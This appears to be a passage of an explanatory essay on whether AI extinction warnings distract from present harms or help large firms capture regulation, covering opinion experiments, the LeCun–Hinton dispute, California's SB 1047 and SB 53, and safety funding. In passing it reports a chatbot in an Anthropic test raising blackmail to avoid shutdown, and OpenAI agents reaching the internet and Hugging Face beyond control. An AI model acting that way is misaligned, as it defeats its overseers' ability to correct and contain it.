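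Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used real news items but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened.

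The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P value corrects for this, and researchers usually count a result as significant if that value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
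|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
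| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, though this is clear only in the first experiment. Only one result favours the critics, a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, which fell just short of statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment, whatever they had read, rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

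Hoes and Gilardi don't appear to have been hoping for a result that helped the safety camp. Hoes contrasted present harms with "sci-fi doom" when announcing it on social media. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a defence of extinction warnings, welcomed the finding but objected to that phrase. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the study's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

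That caution is sensible, because these experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines. Survey respondents can rate both extinction and bias as serious concerns, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics scholars worry mainly about regulators, academics and funders, and about safety advocates winning influential posts. Testing those worries would require tracking grants, hearings and bills over several years and estimating what would have happened without the warnings. The experiments do count strongly against the simpler idea that the public will stop caring about biased or misleading AI once it hears about extinction.

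The published results also bear on whether extinction warnings work as advertising. People who read that AI might destroy humanity came away thinking it slightly more capable of doing so. The warnings would need to have that effect to work as advertising, but readers would also have to want the product, and the published results don't show whether they did.

Extinction may be a poor subject for distracting people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on it have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They want more public pressure for AI governance, and they advise campaigners to talk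 about nearer harms. Safety advocates who follow this advice will spend more time on the subjects that ethics scholars accuse the field of neglecting.

### Moral panic and distraction without a plot

By November 2026 the argument had widened to include nearly everyone who is alarmed about AI. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out that "AI" is a loose label for very different things, including chatbots, climate models and machines that nobody has built. People who denounce AI as a whole treat it as one independent agent. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that companies also like to present it this way, so even sincere protest strengthens the companies' story and hides the people who make the decisions.

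Luccioni and LaCroix call the result a moral panic, sociologists' term for public outrage far out of proportion to the actual harm. In the classic pattern, newspapers exaggerate a minor incident, politicians and other moral authorities condemn a marginal group, and the resulting laws outlast the fear. They think the panic over AI reverses this pattern, because its main promoters are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the AI companies, and its target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own products. These industry warnings continued through the autumn of 2026.

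Luccioni and LaCroix offer a theory but do not measure whether alarm raises a company's value. They also acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of existential risk, which is in tension with the idea of a panic led by executives. The mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves beyond human intelligence in 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed, so the claim that the panic was manufactured is wrong about its central idea.

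The critics are more convincing about responsibility. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data, to examine datasets there. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" AI presented a company's security failure as a quirk of the machine. They are right that ordinary law on cybersecurity and product safety should still apply. But a company can be to blame even when its system does something nobody intended. Safety researchers have predicted failures of control for years, and this one happened to a real company, so it is hard to classify as either a present harm or an imaginary future one.

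Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how hype about artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a human can, can persist without anyone planning it. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" places its promises so far in the future that nobody can check them, and investors keep paying because they fear missing out. Venture capitalists can also present a risky bet as a duty to protect humanity. The theory fits investors better than it fits safety researchers. Belsunces Gonçalves links concern for the far future to a movement that wants to make regulation obsolete, citing Andreessen as an example. But Andreessen attacks the people who warn about extinction, many of whom are asking for regulation.

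The distraction argument is strongest when it doesn't assume a conspiracy. Companies can gain from extinction warnings even if everyone involved is honest and no company encourages the researchers who give them. A minister who organises a summit on AI must choose a theme. If the theme is catastrophe, the guest list will favour people who understand the most advanced models, many of whom work for the companies that build them. Officials then treat the problem as one of engineering, and questions about wages, water or who owns the data are left to a junior department or are not addressed.

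Existential risk may have drawn attention away from other subjects at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, but they defend the choice because international meetings deal with global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of air pollution. That may make the choice reasonable, but other subjects could still have lost attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The same paper says that the usual list of immediate harms pays too little attention to poorer countries such as Kenya, where online misinformation campaigns began before chatbots.

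Luccioni and LaCroix supply some of the best evidence against their own claim that talk of catastrophe is "paralysing efforts to address" concrete harms. They report that opposition to data centres, which strain local power grids and water supplies, became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted construction. Critics say extinction talk hides such material conflicts, yet voters responded to them after more than three years of prominent warnings about human extinction. Perhaps they would have done so sooner without the warnings. But the halts delay AI companies and cost them money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that public alarm mainly serves them.

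## The open-source dispute of 2023 and California's SB 1047

A halt on new data centres costs the whole industry money, but some laws hurt small companies far more than large ones. In the autumn of 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that warnings about extinction would lead to such laws.

LeCun and Ng were both worried for open-source AI. A company that releases a model openly lets anyone download it, alter it and run it on their own computers, usually for free. Many such releases include only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so people also call them open-weight models. A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and the maker can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so some safety researchers want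 limits on releasing the most capable ones. LeCun and Ng thought such limits would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

### The quarrel among the scientists

The dispute began on X in the days before the Bletchley Park summit. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". According to DailyAI, he added that nobody could refute the case for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone", which seems to be a criticism of LeCun's employer. LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture.

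LeCun also told Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun. Two days later LeCun wrote to Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). LeCun was making the useful-idiot charge without using the term, since he treated the scientists as honest people whose warnings three executives could exploit.

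Ng went further, telling *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". According to TheWrap, he also called requiring licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea". His statement that companies create the fear comes close to a manufacture claim, and it fits the facts less well than LeCun's version. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, had said that June that he wasn't worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid.

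Ng could point to some evidence of a motive. In a memo that leaked in 2023, a Google employee complained that open-source developers were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million. But the employee recommended working with those developers and didn't suggest asking the government to restrain them.

LeCun was inconsistent about whether the executives were dishonest. He praised Meta as the one big company that was "not lying about AI existential risk", but then said, as quoted by VentureBeat, that lying was "a big word that I haven't used". He added that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and that they thought they could be trusted with the technology but other people couldn't.

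Hinton, who had left Google in May 2023, replied to Ng that leaving in order to speak freely about the existential threat was a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". This is a good reply to Ng, because a company that wanted to spread fear would have had no reason to make Hinton feel he had to leave first. It doesn't answer LeCun's charge, because someone can leave a company and still inadvertently help it. To answer LeCun, Hinton needed to show either that the danger was real or that the rules he wanted would not favour large companies. He did argue about the danger, but mostly through sarcasm, proposing that people "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer".

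Bengio wrote that week about his reasons for concern and did not address the question of motives. In a Canadian newspaper he described worries that were "keeping me up at night". He and Hinton had also just joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The proposal would have been expensive for the companies, which is a reason to doubt that its supporters were their tools.

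Hassabis had more to explain, because DeepMind was advising the British government on AI ahead of the summit. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He listed misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and loss of control as separate risks, and wanted to start on the last one early rather than "on the eve" of something dangerous. In July 2026 he was more specific, proposing an American-led testing body whose rules would cover the most advanced models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. LeCun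 could fairly call that a barrier to open models, though Google's own models would face it too.

The argument resumed in late November, when the European Union was finishing its AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister who had gone to work for the French startup Mistral, argued against Tegmark. Wei and colleagues report that O lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from the Act's requirements. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Tegmark about regulation and, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, urged readers to tell EU officials that "you don't want big tech to run the world". LeCun opposed regulation because of the same fear of corporate power. Whether that fear is a reason to regulate AI depends on what a particular rule would do.

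### Where LeCun and Ng stand in 2026

LeCun has become harsher. In late 2025 he replied to a senator who had called for regulation after Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack, accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In November he wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", though Anthropic insists it never sought a ban, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

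The October and November charges are in tension, since one is that he is deluded and believes his own warnings, and the other is that he uses them to hype dangers and stay in control. Both could be partly true, but each needs its own evidence.

For the second, LeCun relied on a video of Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony and on the history of GPT-2. Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it at first withheld this language model as too dangerous. 凤凰网's Chinese report *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) says that Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and a smaller public version 6.72, so OpenAI had probably exaggerated the danger of the full one. But OpenAI released the full model openly in November 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make open models illegal. In the testimony, Amodei warned that a developer loses all control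 over a model it releases openly. Legislators might see this as a reason to ban such releases, but the warning isn't a request for a ban.

LeCun has interests too. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which had built its AI strategy on its open model, Llama. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta hoped to make Llama a standard for others to build on, as Google had done with Android for phones. The article nonetheless judged him sincere, because a scientist of his standing could have worked anywhere. He has since left Meta and kept his opinion, the same sort of evidence that Hinton offered about Google. He now chairs AMI Labs, a startup that trains AI on video, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. His company therefore gains if investors lose faith in the models that Anthropic and OpenAI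 sell.

Ng has become more careful about questioning people's sincerity. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) respects the honesty of anyone who sincerely fears extinction and directs his anger at organisations that test which messages will frighten people. He still accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free competitors. He compares them to oil companies, which he says spent years spreading fear of nuclear power. He supports a White House proposal for a federal law that would override state limits on AI development. Ng runs a fund that starts and invests in AI companies, and in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. He therefore has interests on both sides of the dispute, much as Andreessen did.

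### How a rule can favour large firms

LeCun and Ng relied on a sound economic idea. A safety plan, an auditor and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty thousand customers or ten million. TheWrap pointed out that large companies also already have compliance departments.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A large firm has 10 million customers and a small firm has 50,000. Both charge $200 a year per customer, of which $30 is profit. A new rule costs any company it covers $2 million a year.

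| Invented firm | Revenue | Profit without the rule | Profit if the rule covers everyone | Profit if it covers only firms with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $2 billion | $300 million | $298 million | $298 million |
| Small | $10 million | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million | $1.5 million |

If the rule covers everyone, it costs the large firm 20 cents per customer and the small one $40. That is more than the small firm earns from each customer, so it closes. Even if the large firm wins all of the small firm's 50,000 customers, it gains only $1.5 million in profit, less than the $2 million it spends on compliance. With ten such rivals, it would gain 500,000 customers and $15 million, far more than the rule costs it. In general, a large firm profits from a costly rule only if it earns more from the customers it takes from closed rivals than it spends on compliance.

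With a size threshold (last column), the small firm pays nothing and stays in business, while the large firm pays $2 million and gains no customers. A firm starts paying when its revenue grows past $500 million, but the cost is then only 0.4% of its revenue. A large company that wanted protection from small rivals would have to oppose such a threshold or get it lowered.

The open-source worry remains even with the threshold. Suppose the small firm builds its product on a free model from a much larger company. If the rule makes the larger company liable for what strangers do with the model, that company may stop releasing models openly. If a closed replacement then costs the small firm $2 million a year, the firm will again lose half a million, even though the rule never applied to it.

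Other designs spread the burden differently. Bengio and Hinton's group proposed requiring that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, so the obligation would grow with the budget. Elon Musk replied to Ng in 2023 that the risk was giant computing clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). His reply suggests a size threshold for regulation.

### What SB 1047 would have required

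California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best early test of these ideas, because safety advocates helped write it and AI companies had to take sides. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its co-sponsors included two AI safety advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice.

In its final form, the bill covered a model only if the developer used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train it and the computing power cost more than $100 million. In 2024, no model on the market was publicly known to meet these thresholds. Someone who adapted a covered model came under the bill only if the changes cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A startup that built an ordinary product on someone else's model had no duties under the bill.

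Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted version, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. They could not punish employees who reported dangers.

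Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 after companies complained. He dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges for false statements about safety. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It let the attorney general seek penalties for careless practices only after they caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener also added the $10 million floor for adapted models, which addressed a complaint from open-source developers.

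The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". His complaint that the bill left small developers alone was the opposite of LeCun and Ng's fear that rules would crush them.

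### Who supported it

| Party | Position on SB 1047 | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice | For | Co-sponsors, 2024 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Public campaign from June 2024 |
| Meta | Against | Letter to Wiener, June 2024 |
| Google | Against | Letter, summer 2024 |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then mildly in favour | Letters of 23 July and 21 August 2024 |
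| OpenAI | Against | Letter to Wiener, August 2024 |
| Elon Musk | For | Post on X, 26 August 2024 |

Anthropic's support was lukewarm. Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Musk also backed the bill, though he said it was a tough call. His company xAI planned models large enough for the bill to cover, so the rules would bind him as well as his competitors.

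The scientists split as they had in 2023, with Hinton and Bengio supporting the bill and LeCun and Ng opposing it. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it. Many of them were contradicting a current or former employer, which suggests they were not speaking for those companies.

These positions fit poorly with LeCun and Ng's version of the accusation. They had said that large companies wanted strict rules and that safety advocates were helping to get them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the strict bill that safety advocates wrote. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 to require licences, and 15 months later his company opposed the bill, which required none. The makers of closed models would have gained most if the bill had driven open models off the market, yet two of the three largest opposed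 it.

Still, SB 1047 is an imperfect test of what large companies want. It spared their small rivals, so it gave the large companies little protection from competition, and a company might reject it while hoping for a licensing law that would keep newcomers out. The episode is better evidence about the safety advocates, who put the burden on the biggest companies when they had the chance to draft a law. If those companies had been using them successfully, the advocates would presumably have written a bill the companies liked.

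Dan Hendrycks, one of the bill's sponsors, came closest to being one of Yandle's bootleggers. He directs the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for testing AI models. Critics pointed out that a law requiring safety tests and audits could bring it customers. Hendrycks gave up his stake in July 2024 and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Until then, the claim that he stood to benefit had some force, though he had been warning about AI well before the company existed.

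A company that opposes a state bill may also want a weak federal law. OpenAI argued in its letter that the federal government should make the rules, but Congress had made none at the time. Wei and colleagues list a poor federal policy that overrides state laws among the possible outcomes of capture. They also note that many companies publicly support regulation of general-purpose AI but are much less supportive in private. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cite a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". If capture in AI happens this way, people who campaign for strict rules are hindering the companies.

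### SB 53

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law doesn't require outside audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

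Anthropic, which already published the kind of safety policy SB 53 requires, endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues in early 2024 that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic may have had that advantage in mind, and Amodei has since proposed federal legislation of his own. But because of the revenue threshold, the competitors that must catch up are other very large companies, so the small developers LeCun and Ng wanted to protect lose little.

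### Research on how capture happens

Both main studies of regulatory capture in AI find that companies work mostly to prevent or weaken regulation. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and non-profits, and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

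Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and selective control of information in nine. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors. One of those experts thought barriers to entry mattered little when a training run costs a billion dollars, since few newcomers could afford one. Another said that AI companies weren't seeking protection because they had not yet managed to sell their products. This second reason no longer holds, because by August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), and so had income to protect.

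The interviews also show how an honest researcher can be useful to a company. One expert explained that companies can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs", instead of paying anyone to change their mind. They do this with advisory posts, professorships and research partnerships. The researcher says nothing false and may not notice that the company passed over a colleague with less convenient views. Companies can do this with any opinion they like, including that AI is safe. An AI ethics researcher told the interviewers about asking a group of people at an academic conference, who were very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

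Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of the accusers. Their list includes LeCun and Andreessen, and it also cites Altman's Senate hearing. The study's sample was small and mostly American, and the experts reported their impressions of lobbying that companies mostly do in private.

Birhane and colleagues worked from news reports instead. They built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups:

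- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who take jobs in the industry
- market influence, such as technical standards set by the companies themselves
- evasion of existing law
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as sponsored research and hype

Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, for a total of 249 instances. Twenty-five articles came from the team's own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The two also found arguments used to justify capture in 49 articles. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16% of all the articles and complaints about red tape in 15%.

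The most telling result for the useful-idiot charge is that the taxonomy has no entry for exaggerating a danger to win strict rules, though it has entries for playing down risks and for posing as a guardian of safety without doing anything meaningful. The recurring arguments that Birhane and colleagues identified all favour fewer rules, later rules or rules that companies write for themselves. Yet their sample covers the months around the Bletchley summit, when warnings of extinction were most prominent and LeCun was accusing three chief executives of exploiting them. Several of the researchers are long-standing critics of the industry, so they had no obvious reason to overlook such a tactic.

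The counts are rough. The two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The counts also depend heavily on which articles were chosen, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these tactics changed a law. Reuters might also never report on a company that quietly encouraged frightening research to get a licensing law.

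## The "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge and OpenAI's subpoenas

Rich donors have openly funded work on AI risk for about a decade. Critics say this money has bought influence in Washington, friendly journalism and public fear of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI and cryptocurrency, called this the "Doomer Industrial Complex". That autumn, several small non-profits revealed that OpenAI, suspecting that Elon Musk was behind its critics, had subpoenaed their funding records.

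### Fellows in Washington

In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon wrote that the network wanted policymakers to put the risk of an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, "potentially boxing out other worries and benefiting top AI companies". Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story in Fortune, wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

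"Covertly" fits poorly today, because the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that places the fellows, publishes a list of them. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge's case for donating to it, adds that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. A critic would see that record as lasting influence rather than the success a donor would see.

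The donors' motive is harder to explain than a company's, because Moskovitz and Tuna were giving money away and a foundation gains no customers by having a fellow in a senator's office. Bordelon pointed to the network's ties with the leading AI firms, and some of the donors had invested early in Anthropic. But donors who believe the warnings about AI also have an ordinary reason to fund this work, as donors to cancer research do.

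The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Stretton thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress", which is imprecise because a foundation, not an AI company, was paying them, but his worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable.

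The same article gives an example of real influence. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a White House action due the following week. President Biden issued his executive order on AI at the end of that month. The order also dealt with present harms, so these advisers had not kept other concerns out of it.

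*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico article, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington who said that repetition alone was pushing lawmakers to focus on existential risk, and that people had "skipped entirely over" research into whether the risk exists. Politico withheld the researcher's name because the researcher feared losing funding. If people in the field expect to lose their grants for dissenting, donors can affect what they say without giving them instructions.

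### What the billion dollars consists of

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has done much of the research into this funding. She has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she traces much of the groups' funding to four men with ties to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. She puts the four men's combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion.

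About half of that figure, $665 million, comes from one gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2021. Two summaries of public grant data had put the total at $500 million and $883 million. In a post reproduced on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that both had left out FLI's money, and she raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. FLI also works on other dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Weiss-Blatt calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor, which seems true only if Buterin's gift is excluded.

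The total also covers different kinds of work. Some of it paid for fellows and campaigns, but Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy takes a more technical approach and has funded research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended. When Sacks called the whole billion "propaganda money", he included this technical research.

Funding for journalism is closer to what Sacks described. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, reports that the Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI, pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it funds and as much as $20,000 for some. Tarbell also pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at major newsrooms. Dossier concludes that this funding explains why the press treats AI like a horror film. Its case would be stronger if it showed that the funded articles contained more errors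 than others, or that Tarbell rejected proposals likely to reach reassuring conclusions.

Advocates have also begun paying for videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that FLI had funded 30 media projects since the previous year and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. That comes to $1.2 million a year, about 0.2% of what it received from Buterin. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen content creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean either workplace automation or catastrophe.

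Drew Spartz, a speaker at the fellowship's closing event, described how the subject can reward exaggeration. He had made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing people to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first, but it drew 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The incentive to exaggerate came from the audience, so a creator without a donor would have had it too.

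The AI industry also spends money on politics. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* describes Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many restrictions on AI, as having $100 million. That is far more than FLI plans to spend on videos, though the fund's money goes to election campaigning. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, complained to The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field and led policymakers to neglect AI's effects on civil rights.

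### Sacks against Anthropic, then against the donors

Sacks first criticized a company, Anthropic. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared people today to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at modern AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He described himself as an optimist about technology and urged the public to make companies like his own publish more about their systems' risks.

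Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The essay is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because demanding more openness from the largest developers does little to keep newcomers out. Anthropic had also just supported California's SB 53, whose revenue threshold spares nearly all startups.

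*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic in the dispute. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about making AI beneficial. But Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vance himself had suggested, in a speech in Paris in February 2025, that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors.

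In November, Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. This applies the manufacture claim to public opinion instead of to the researchers. He pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to donors' money.

Results from other countries in the same poll make that explanation unlikely. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*, which published these figures, gives 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands, so Americans are about as wary as people in some other rich countries. The American figure had also risen by four percentage points since 2022, a period that included the pause letter and the most prominent extinction warnings. If donors were paying to make the public afraid of AI, their spending had very little effect.

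Weiss-Blatt's own writing weakens Sacks's argument here. In a newsletter item that the directory Reletter quotes, she wrote that years of "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate with the public". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and unemployment, fears that "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

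Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case when she describes the organisations. She calls them a top-down movement and, in *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, a "well-oiled machine". Adelstein thinks the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister", since hundreds of university labs, blogs and non-profits can use the same language without coordinating. A few donors do pay for much of the field, and a map of shared funders is good evidence of that, but it can't show whether the groups take orders.

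Leicht suggests that Sacks made safety advocates his main target, even though they are friendlier to technology than many of its other critics, because he could attack them without starting a fight in his own party. In his account, the Republican Party contains no effective altruists, but powerful Republicans do worry about jobs and children's mental health. By 2026, a new AI model had led Trump officials to reconsider their dismissal of the warnings, according to Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

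### Paying for a view and creating it

A donation to a worried researcher doesn't show whether the donor caused the worry or picked someone who was already worried. Donors can pick like-minded people just as companies can, a practice that one expert described to Wei and colleagues. Even if this selection changes no one's opinion, it may change what legislators hear, because people with funding can afford to be in Washington.

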